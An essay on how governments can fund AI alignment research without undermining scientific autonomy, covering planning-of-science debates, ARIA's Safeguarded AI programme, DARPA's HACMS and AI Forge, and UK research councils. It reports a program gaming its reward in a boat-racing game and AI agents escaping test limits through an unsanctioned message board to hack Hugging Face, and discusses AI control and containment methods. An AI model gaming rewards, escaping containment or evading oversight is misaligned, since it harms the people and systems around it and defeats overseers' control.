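# Steering Public Research Toward AI Alignment Without Undermining Scientific Autonomy

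## What is being steered, and what would count as undermining scientific autonomy?

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is also a young research field, which the British government and others now fund. Public funding steers science by using money, rules or rewards to change which problems researchers work on. Scientific autonomy is researchers' freedom to choose their problems and methods, and to reach and publish their own conclusions. A government that wants more alignment research has to steer some researchers towards it, and the challenge is to do this without taking away the freedom that makes their research valuable.

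### The problem and the case for public money

A well-known example of misalignment comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI trained a program to play. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described the result in 2016. The researchers meant the program to finish the race ahead of the other boats, as people understand the aim of the game, but they rewarded it for its score, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled the wrong way round the course, but its average score was still about 20 per cent above that of human players.

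Current systems act in places where such errors do more harm. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, described one incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Kokotajlo put the number of agents at about a thousand in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). Neither Onwurah nor Kokotajlo explained what training had rewarded, so the incident is firmer evidence of weak containment than of a badly chosen reward.

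The public has a reason to pay for alignment research even though the companies that build AI systems are rich. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that firms do less research than would be best for society, because a firm bears the whole cost of its research but collects only part of the benefit when others can use what it learns. A method for keeping a powerful AI system under control, for example, would help the inventor's rivals and protect people who never bought anything from any of these companies.

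Companies do fund alignment research that improves their products, since a chatbot that ignores instructions sells badly. The shortage should therefore be worst for research that has no customers yet, such as methods for systems that nobody sells today, or that might produce unwelcome results, such as tests that could show a current product to be unsafe. Nelson and Arrow's reasoning implies that there will be a shortfall, but not how large it will be.

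British ministers have made a somewhat different argument. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for a public body on the grounds that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. Both reasons support public testing more directly than they support research grants. Peter Kyle, the science secretary when Britain announced its fund for alignment research, spoke more directly to the case for grants in a UK government press release, where he described alignment as making systems "behave as we want them to" and called research on it crucial.

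The current official view is more urgent. On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute, a government research body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, wrote to the prime minister about the risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and one member published the exchange (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The passage most relevant to research funding was reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times,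 2026). In it, the directors saw "significant limitations" in today's methods for keeping AI safe and knew of no reliable evidence that these methods would be good enough for much more capable systems.

This is the judgement of two informed officials, not a measurement, and their institute has some stake in the conclusion because it runs its own alignment fund. But the judgement fits what the institute wrote seven weeks earlier in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress in capabilities had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. The government answered with four principles for an international agreement, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in, which describes alignment without using the word.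 The same announcement pointed to £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not mention grants for alignment research.

### Three instruments and four decisions

Governments have three main ways of directing researchers toward a problem like AI alignment. One is the ARPA model, named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Defense Department founded in 1958 and now calls DARPA. Under this model, a single programme director with a fixed term designs a programme, picks the teams, and redirects or stops them as results come in. Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme applies the model to alignment.

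A research council awards grants mainly on the judgement of expert reviewers. It reserves some of its money for announced themes and spends the rest on curiosity-driven research, where applicants propose their own problems. British councils follow the Haldane principle, which lets ministers set broad priorities but leaves decisions on individual proposals to experts.

In a challenge prize, a sponsor offers a reward to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The sponsor does not have to judge who should try or how, but it must know beforehand what would count as success, and entrants who fail usually bear their own costs.

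Under any of these arrangements, somebody has to make four decisions: how much money a field receives, which problems within the field to work on, which projects and people to support, and which methods to use and which conclusions to publish. The instruments differ in who makes each decision.

| Decision level | ARPA-style agency | Research council | Challenge prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money per field | Ministers set the agency's budget; its leaders divide it among programmes | Ministers set budgets and broad priorities; the council divides the money further | The sponsor sets the purse |
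| 2. Problems within a field | The programme director, with the approval of the agency's leaders | The council in themed calls; applicants in curiosity-driven funding | The sponsor, by writing the goal and the test |
| 3. Projects and people | The programme director | Expert reviewers | Nobody in advance: entrants select themselves and judges choose the winner |
| 4. Methods, conclusions and publication | The teams, though the director can redirect or stop them; contracts govern publication | The researchers, within the terms of the grant | Entrants choose their methods; the prize rules govern disclosure |

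Level 1 is political everywhere, and few scientists object, since someone has to divide a public budget. At the other end, everyone would agree that a funder undermines autonomy by rewriting a team's conclusions, and that a minister does so by picking individual grants because the applicants are friends or the topic is popular. The main disagreement is about level 2, where a government has to act if it wants more work on alignment and less on something else.

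Scientific autonomy depends on a researcher's other options as well as on who decides. A programme director has more power over a project than any council does, but a scientist who dislikes the programme can decline to join it if other funding is available. If the programme were the field's only source of funds, its director would set the field's agenda.

### The argument over planning science

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, made the classic case for planning research in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He estimated that Britain spent about 0.1 per cent of its national income on research, and he thought poor organisation wasted much of it. Bernal read the history of science as a record of discoveries prompted by practical needs, so he saw no conflict between serving the public and doing good work. He wanted scientists to do the planning through their own organisations,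 with plans loose enough to change as results arrived. Applied to alignment, his reasoning implies that scientists and government should set research priorities together and pay for the work, because the need is plain and the market will not meet it. This argument assumes that the planners know which lines of research will help meet the need.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had watched the planning movement closely, denied that anyone could know this. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. Giving everyone a duplicate set helps little, because the team then barely outperforms its best member. The work goes fast only when all the helpers can see the puzzle and each responds to the piece someone else has just placed. A central director would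 limit the team to what one person can notice.

Scientists follow one another's progress by reading publications. Polanyi argued that no one understands more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring specialities, and these overlapping judgments create common standards from astronomy to medicine. He thought funding should follow those standards toward the fields that are growing, whether the money comes from the state or a private donor. He objected to steering science toward outside purposes, writing, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

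As evidence, he recalled that on a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell could not think of a single technical use for the theory of relativity. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story shows that Einstein could not have been aiming at the bomb, but it supports the wider claim less well, because the bomb came out of the Manhattan Project, among the most closely directed research programmes in history. Physicists had begun the research freely, and a government then directed it towards a goal it had chosen.

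Polanyi's other evidence comes from the same year, when the committee that distributed public money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. After a year the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. One concerned analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester told Polanyi about it, although he held a chair in chemistry there. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on spontaneous growth. But it is a weak test of planning, because the lists came without money.

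Polanyi also allowed exceptions. He wrote that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in emergencies, and he left the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. Alignment has a claim to both exceptions if the AI Security Institute is right about the pace of events. The jigsaw is also difficult to apply to AI because the helpers must work in sight of one another, and much of the relevant research goes on inside companies that choose what to publish. By Polanyi's reasoning, the remedy would be more disclosure, at level 4, before any planning at level 2.

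Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, assumed that governments would have to choose between fields and wanted them to give their reasons. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, reprinted from 1963, looked for a scale of values for comparing fields as different as oceanography and particle physics. Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, summarizes the scale. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are the field's value for technology, its value for society, and its scientific merit, which Weinberg measured by how much it illuminates neighbouring fields.

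Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight and graded five fields, in a passage that the notes *Criteria for scientific choice I II* reproduce at length. Molecular biology ranked highest. High-energy physics had superb people and plenty to do, but he found it remote from other sciences and demanding a great deal of talent. Nuclear energy, his own field, did well. The behavioural sciences, the closest match to alignment, had able researchers and questions that touch every part of human life, but he doubted that the researchers saw how to attack their important problems. He thought it fortunate that their funding was tiny, as it had to be while they lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure".

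Victor Weisskopf, then the head of the European physics laboratory CERN, accepted the criteria but not the grade for high-energy physics. In *Two Open Letters*, he and Weinberg disagreed about what "remote" meant. Weisskopf argued that the structure of the proton and neutron underlies all matter and so all of science. Weinberg answered that scientists in hardly any other field were waiting for the results. Both men knew the field and shared the criteria but still graded it differently, so a government should not expect a scoring system to settle what support alignment research deserves.

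Criteria may still be more useful than rankings. Bromley, who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, once chaired a survey that ranked some 69 branches of physics, and he said that doing so makes enemies. He came to think that advisers should agree on criteria and leave the ranking until the final budget decisions, because criteria last longer than priorities, which can change overnight, as they did on 11 September 2001. American astronomers had benefited for decades from a ranked queue of projects, but that success made them reluctant to reorder it, even as they made discoveries like the accelerating expansion of the universe. A ranked list of alignment problems would become outdated much sooner.

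In his second article, from 1964, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same end. This rule is less familiar but suits alignment better. His example was a $200 million annual budget for slowing population growth in India, which a government could spend on studying fertility or on distributing existing contraceptives. By the same rule, alignment research should compete for money with inspecting AI companies or slowing them down, rather than with astronomy.

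In the 1970s, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele, Wolfgang Krohn and their colleagues at a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg argued that the effect of outside steering depends on a field's maturity. They described three phases. In the first, researchers have no shared theory and work by trial and error, so outsiders can set them goals, but the results stay piecemeal. In the second, a theory takes shape and its unsolved problems determine what researchers must do next, so outside goals mostly get in the way. Outsiders can direct the theory's further development toward practical ends only in the third phase, once its basics are complete. The group called this step finalization. In fluid mechanics, the standard illustration, physicists had the basic equations by the middle of the nineteenth century, and the needs of aircraft design later shaped the special theories that engineers built on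 them.

Critics in West Germany attacked the finalization thesis as a licence for political control. The history of technology is a harder problem for the thesis, because engineers improved the steam engine for a century before thermodynamics explained how it worked, and today's AI systems work without a mature theory to explain them. The thesis is therefore more convincing about steering theory than about steering engineering, and alignment research includes both theory and engineering.

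The basic theory of alignment is incomplete. *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute's agenda for its Alignment Project fund, sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. The institute organized the agenda by academic discipline, refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas, and welcomes proposals on problems outside its own list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international agenda, has seven headings under risk assessment alone. This breadth is not itself evidence of an incomplete theory, since chemistry is also broad, but chemists share a theory that explains how their topics connect. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether blocking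 dangerous actions or designing systems not to attempt them will work when a system is more capable than its overseers.

On the Starnberg group's account, a government can therefore buy experiments, tools and trained people in alignment, but it cannot order a theory by a given date. Weinberg's grading suggests spending little until better starting points appear, but finding them takes research that somebody has to fund. If the need is as urgent as Bernal's argument requires and the way forward as hard to foresee as Polanyi believed, it is sensible to be generous at level 1 and undogmatic at level 2, and to fund approaches that contradict one another.

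### Two reasons for valuing autonomy

Defenders of scientific autonomy often make two arguments without distinguishing them, that free researchers produce better science and that freedom protects findings powerful people would rather not hear. Polanyi made both. He used the jigsaw analogy to argue that freedom produces better results, and in his closing pages he defended a society that assures its members "the right to speak the truth as they know it".

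The claim about better science is empirical and concerns levels 2 and 3. It might hold for mathematics but not for vaccine trials. If programme directors chose better alignment problems than applicants do, it would support letting the directors choose. Protecting unwelcome findings concerns level 4, and the case for it holds even where freedom reduces research output. For example, a team with a public grant might test a method for controlling AI systems and find that it fails on stronger models. The company that sells those models may not want this published, and neither may a government that has promised growth from AI. But the grant was worth making only if the team could report that result.

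A government can thus undermine autonomy either by making choices that researchers are better placed to make or by making some findings risky to report. Dividing decisions into levels does not keep these problems separate. A programme director who is allowed to stop a project at level 3 can use that power to punish a conclusion at level 4, and a team that expects this may never write the conclusion down.

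An agency's distance from government protects its researchers from pressure by politicians, but not from pressure by the industry whose products they study. During the committee hearing on the institute's letter, Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Onwurah's letter raised a related concern about ARIA, whose chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what stopped commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic, though she did not allege that anyone had interfered with a project.

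## How does an ARPA-style agency direct research toward alignment?

An ARPA-style agency gives its programme director a budget and a deadline. At DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a briefing for organisations seeking contracts, the deputy director described ARPA's founding as a "never again" response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had surprised the United States a year earlier. ARIA, Britain's version of the agency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI.

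### From recruitment to termination

The agency begins by recruiting a director, usually a working scientist or engineer, for a fixed term, typically three to five years at DARPA. A director who will leave soon has little to gain from continuing a failing project, but also has little time to learn the job.

The director then writes down what the programme should make possible. DARPA's staff answer a list of questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. They include what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, and which tests along the way would show progress. ARIA publishes the equivalent document as a "programme thesis" and invites criticism of it. One of ARIA's conditions is that the result must be unlikely to come about without the agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis by that programme's first director, moved the call for practical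 applications from last place to second after readers questioned whether anyone could use the tools.

Most programmes are too large for one team, so the director divides them into technical areas whose results have to fit together. In Safeguarded AI, some teams would build a mathematical language, others would train AI systems to use it, and others would try the results on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. The director defines what each area must contribute, whereas the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw choose which piece to place next. Dalrymple did leave his theorists some of that freedom. He proposed to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and expected them to change problems every quarter or even every month if the results gave them reason to.

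Each technical area then has its own call for proposals, which sets out the goals, funding and deadline. At ARIA, internal and external evaluators read the bids and help interview a shortlist, and anyone with a conflict of interest must stand aside. ARIA can also reject every bid in a round, as the current call for its *Safeguarded AI* programme states.

A team that wins a contract may not receive the whole sum. When ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for software tools, it planned projects of 27 to 30 months with a "go/no-go" decision after the first twelve. DARPA also ties money to milestones. Its CLARA programme on high-assurance AI, which took proposals until April 2026, pays for demonstrations, reports and participation in competitive hackathons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. If a team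 misses a milestone, or outside changes make the milestone irrelevant, the director can redirect the team or end its work.

### HACMS, the precedent

ARIA's staff cite DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme as evidence that their technical approach can work. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS long before she became ARIA's chief executive. Its researchers used formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification. Such a proof covers every input a program might receive, not just the ones tested.

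HACMS set a "blue team" of researchers against a "red team" of professional hackers. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study, the blue team started with a hobbyist's quadcopter, rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on the main computer into sealed partitions. The red team could take over the original quadcopter but not the new one. The blue team then moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies with or without a crew. The hackers soon controlled its flight computer, although Boeing's engineers had thought the helicopter was immune to attack. After the blue team reworked the software, the hackers spent six weeks trying to get back in and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the camera software, and they could not break out of that partition, even in a flight with two test pilots aboard.

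According to Cofer (2018), who worked on the project, the red team had the source code and all the design documents. The result therefore did not depend on secrecy. After the work ended in 2017, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention, not just hackers it had hired, to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

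The proofs covered a limited set of properties. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher listed memory safety, protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages, and a guarantee that the vehicle would act on authenticated ones. A vehicle that followed an authenticated order to fly into a hillside could still satisfy all of them. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes HACMS for not considering how seemingly harmless commands could make an aircraft fail.

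The director of HACMS also had a test that everyone could understand, which was whether the hackers got in. Alignment researchers rarely have such a test.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple wanted to extend this kind of proof from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. He started from a weakness in the usual safety tests, which cover only the cases that testers try. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model, count the unsafe answers, and release the model if the rate is low enough, but users will ask other questions. Red-teaming has the same limit, because even skilled people cannot try everything.

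He proposed a stronger condition. Let I be the set of all plausible starting conditions for the place where the system will work, which may be infinite. For every condition C in I, the system must satisfy:

P(the system causes an unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

where p is a limit that people have agreed on beforehand. An evaluation estimates an average over a sample, while this condition has to hold in the worst case. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only after a proof had shown that the condition holds. This takes three ingredients.

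The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For an electricity grid, it would cover how demand varies, how batteries charge and what happens when a line fails. AI models would draft it from scientific papers and data, and human experts would check every change, much as programmers review code.

The specification states what counts as safe, in terms of that world model. One of Dalrymple's examples requires a probability below one in 10,000 that anyone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing excludes accidents that would have happened anyway.

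The proof shows that the AI system meets the specification. Finding one may be extremely hard, so Dalrymple gave the search to powerful AI models, which would have to produce a certificate that a small, simple program can check. Nobody needs to trust the model that found the proof, since a false proof would fail the check. When a proof fails, the checker can return the case where it failed, and developers can train the system on that case and try again.

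Some systems face situations too varied for a single proof in advance. For these, Dalrymple described a check that runs during operation. Before each action, a verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

The gatekeeper limits what an AI system can bring about without changing what the system is trying to do. It therefore addresses the first of the AI Security Institute's two challenges, preventing dangerous actions even when a system attempts them. Dalrymple's larger hope was that governments and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if the programme showed that such systems make money in at least one narrow field. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the agreement could hold if reaching safety took less than 15 years and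 the guaranteed systems earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The basic objection to this approach is that a proof is about a model, and the model may be wrong. The hillside order shows that this applies even to software, and a model of the physical world can leave out much more. Dalrymple's reply was to model ignorance explicitly. The proof would cover a family of possible worlds, including uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability, and monitors would compare incoming data with the model and raise an alarm when the two diverged. This helps when the model is wrong about something that it includes and the sensors measure, but an influence that nobody thought to include could still cause harm before the monitors raised an alarm.

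The specification may also be wrong. In the boat-racing game, a proof that the program would score well would have been true, and the boat would still have gone round in circles on fire. Dalrymple wanted domain experts and affected groups to write the specifications with help from AI. His successor as director, Ammann, acknowledged in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the difficulty remains. She wrote that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. This is a gain if the specification is much shorter than the system it governs, as it probably is for a grid controller. But nobody knows how to write a short specification for an assistant that gives millions of people advice.

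The approach is also limited to subjects that can be modeled well. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications ruled out fields where scientists disagree about the basics, where the important quantities are hard to measure, or where tiny initial differences make outcomes unpredictable. These criteria allow work on electricity grids and supply chains but exclude human persuasion and politics, which are the focus of many of the worst fears about advanced AI. Supporters therefore have to argue that guaranteed systems in narrow fields would be valuable enough to make riskier uses unnecessary, which is an economic claim.

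Modern neural networks are also so large that an exact proof that one keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, as Ammann conceded. She hoped to use learned certificates instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If it always falls until the system comes to rest, the system is stable. Finding such a function for a complicated controller is difficult, but AI can do it, and checking the function is much easier.

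Dalrymple also expected the objection that nobody would use guaranteed systems while ordinary AI was cheaper and more capable, and he planned to answer it with demonstrations. That objection ultimately damaged the original plan more than any of the mathematical ones did.

### The £18 million phase

The programme's machine-learning area was meant to turn commercial AI models into parts of a gatekeeper. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money, to a single new non-profit in Britain. An early ARIA planning document named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as the scientific director who would support it. ARIA opened the competition to everyone on 25 June 2025 and offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they developed full proposals.

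Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a bid would be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to ten on the science and up to 40 on the organisation's governance, security and funding. Applicants had to show that outside funders had committed at least £3.6 million, conditional on the bid winning. ARIA preferred to see letters from key recruits promising to join. It barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards.

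ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. He now thought that commercial models would soon acquire many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to develop, and that he would probably choose no team. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive at the time approved the decision on a call. The interview doesn't date the decision, but Dalrymple recalled that it was close to the application deadline, so it probably came weeks before the public explanation.

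ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* team then announced a second cancellation on its programme page. ARIA had funded small teams to prepare applications outside computing, but would not hold the larger round it had planned for the best of them. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA would consider extending a few. The *Safeguarded AI* team had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general chat interface. That plan assumed that high-risk models might stay off the open market, which ARIA no longer believed.

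Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped to run it since before its launch, became director. Her thesis sets out a different programme:

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody can guarantee that advanced AI will act safely | AI writes software faster than people can verify it |
| Machine learning | A secure non-profit adapts leading models, for £18 million | Cancelled; the money goes to verification tools |
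| First applications | Systems such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
| Wider aim | A consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that withstands attacks and failures better |

The tools are meant for AI agents more than for people. Ammann described a shared store in which many agents work in parallel and every theorem comes with a proof that the system has checked. Interfaces would let a small human team audit what the agents produce. ARIA wants to release the tools as open-source software. By May 2026 it had committed all the funding for the tools but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

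By early December 2026, ARIA was taking proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central red team attacks each system they verify. The program closely resembles DARPA's HACMS program, except that AI does most of the proving.

### A quick correction or a change of purpose?

Supporters of the ARPA model can point to ARIA's cancellation of the £18 million project as an example of the model's chief strength. The project would have run from early 2026 until the end of 2027, developing abilities that AI companies were about to provide anyway. ARIA's own rule is not to fund what would happen without its money. Three people discussed the cancellation, a fourth approved it, and ARIA redirected the money.

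Later evidence is consistent with Dalrymple's forecast. Ammann cited a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. The test measured programming, which is related to verification but not the same.

The speed of the decision is easier to establish than its quality, because ARIA's account comes from people who made the decision and nobody can observe what the non-profit would have achieved. ARIA had reason to foresee the problem. In its June call, ARIA asked bidders to predict their results over two years while allowing for general progress in AI, "assuming no slowdown". The answers would have helped show whether the project was still worth funding. If ARIA stopped before the deadline, as seems likely, it decided without most of those answers.

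The official reason also explains only part of what ARIA cancelled. Better commercial models may remove the need for a new group to develop the same abilities, but they do not provide an independent organisation with strong security and a board bound to serve the public. ARIA had given the design of that organisation four times as many pages as the science. ARIA could reasonably answer that a governance structure with no research to govern is not worth £18 million. But the original thesis called for such a body because the research could help people misuse AI as well as prevent accidents, and commercial developers now have those abilities without the safeguards ARIA had demanded.

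The other reading is that the programme drifted from aligning advanced AI to securing software. The stated goals support this. In 2024 ARIA promised "a new era for AI safety", but the current page uses the phrase "societal resilience". A formally verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as the first demonstration, would protect a water company from hackers whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The programme also depends on other people's progress on alignment. Ammann listed among her open questions whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, and whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because this affects how much AI can help the tools.

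The programme is still connected to alignment, because secure software limits the damage that a misaligned AI system can do. The agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, needed weaknesses to exploit. Dalrymple added in the interview that AI companies could use the tools in training, where a model that must prove its code correct for every case has fewer ways to cheat than one that only has to pass some tests. Both benefits are plausible but more modest than the original aim. Perhaps half of the present programme counts as research on how to make a very capable system do what we intend, and the work on specifications and human oversight counts more than the firewalls.

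ARIA made these changes deliberately. It announced each one and gave reasons, and Ammann said plainly that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. But the changes show how much an ARPA-style programme depends on a few people's judgement. The new emphasis matches the best-known work of Fisher, who was ARIA's incoming chief executive at the time of the first cancellation. That may be a coincidence, since the case for cybersecurity was strong by then and Dalrymple presented the firewall as his own idea.

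Applicants bore part of the burden of this flexibility. ARIA had covered the preparation costs of its first-phase teams, but the second phase was open to anyone, and outsiders had spent up to three months writing bids, approaching donors and asking people to commit to jobs that never existed. Stopping early saved them little beyond the interviews. The teams already building tools kept their contracts but lost a partner. Under the original timetable, the new non-profit would have approved their requirements in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of their code in 2027. Ammann's thesis lists maintenance among the things ARIA has yet to work out.

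An agency could keep the power to cancel and still share the cost of bidding more fairly, for example by asking for a five-page proposal before a 50-page one, or by paying every shortlisted bidder a fixed sum. Otherwise, what happened to the last people who tried to found a new organisation may deter others.

### DARPA after the AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control, and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA responded with AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

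DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), gives the same economic reason for public funding as Nelson and Arrow, that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Much of the agenda is alignment research under another name. DARPA defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", and asks for models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance. One challenge concerns goals that developers specify badly, or that a model learns in training and then misapplies in a new situation. Another is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that the agents may not be trustworthy. DARPA also wants interpretability methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision, since many current methods only show that some feature was correlated with it.

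The programme has a military purpose as well as a scientific one. DARPA hopes it will steer AI developers towards capabilities that national security needs, such as agents that handle information at different levels of classification. Control here means obedience to an authorised operator, so a system could fully meet the standard while carrying out an order that most people would consider harmful.

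AI Forge also differs from the ARPA model in who makes the choices. DARPA drew the first agenda partly from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges. This gave the companies whose models the researchers will study an early say at level 2. The universities that will do the research joined later. A Governing Council, rather than a single director, picks the projects, and a non-profit called Riverside Research handles the contracts.

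Under the rules on GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page, awards last twelve months, and each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. Universities therefore do much of the selection before the council sees any proposals. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Teams get access to leading models and computing power, and DARPA wants them to release their results under permissive open-source licences. In a June 2026 letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA programme manager Matthew Marge told universities to expect between $750,000 and $3 million or more per project, but the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million.

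DARPA's *AI Forge* office counted nearly 130 responses to its request for information. The first round had closed by August 2026, when the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* page listed a second set of challenges, including how to control AI systems that do research on their own. A new heading, assurance, covered how to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human experts. The page still named no funded team, sixteen months after the Action Plan asked for the programme.

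## How do research councils steer, and what does the Haldane principle allow ministers to decide?

Research councils divide a programme director's job among many people. Council staff write the call for proposals, outside experts judge the proposals, and the winners run their own projects. Britain has seven councils, each covering a group of disciplines. Since 2018 they have belonged to a single public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which spends more than £9 billion a year.

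### From call to funding line

Suppose a computer scientist wants to test whether AI models can hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The natural place to apply for funding is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Its standard grant scheme has no set theme or closing date, so the applicant can propose any problem within the council's subjects at any time.

EPSRC's staff check that a proposal falls within the council's remit and send it to outside researchers, usually three or more, who score the idea, the plan and the team. The applicant reads their anonymous comments and has about two weeks to reply. If the reviews are poor, the proposal goes no further.

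The surviving proposals go to a panel of researchers. Two or three members study each one, along with its reviews and the applicant's reply, and present it to the rest. The panel then ranks the proposals, and staff fund the list from the top down until the money runs out. The last proposal funded marks the funding line. If a panel has £8 million and thirty proposals that cost £1 million each, the ninth-ranked proposal goes unfunded even if every reviewer rated it highly.

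A successful applicant has more freedom than a contractor to ARIA or DARPA, because the council rarely redirects a project or stops it to fund a better one. But applicants often wait more than six months for a decision, and UKRI hopes to halve its processing times by 2031, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Update on the new UKRI strategy and delivery plan* (2026). ARIA, by comparison, opened and abandoned its £18 million competition within about five months.

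Winning a grant also costs the university money, since the council normally pays only 80 per cent of a project's full cost. Bridges (2026) reported in *Policy update* that British universities lost £6.2 billion on research grants in 2023–24. A university short of money therefore has a reason to discourage a proposal before any reviewer sees it.

### Steering without choosing projects

The panel ranks the proposals, but it doesn't decide which proposals it receives or how many can be funded. A council can therefore change what scientists study without changing the panel's rankings, most simply by moving money between themes. If projects cost £1 million each, moving £10 million from chemistry to AI means ten more AI projects and ten fewer chemistry projects get funded, while both panels work as before.

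A targeted call accepts only proposals on a problem the council has named. One recent UKRI call, on AI adoption, brings AI specialists together with researchers in priority areas of science and engineering. Someone who studies deceptive models could win that money only by proposing work on a different topic.

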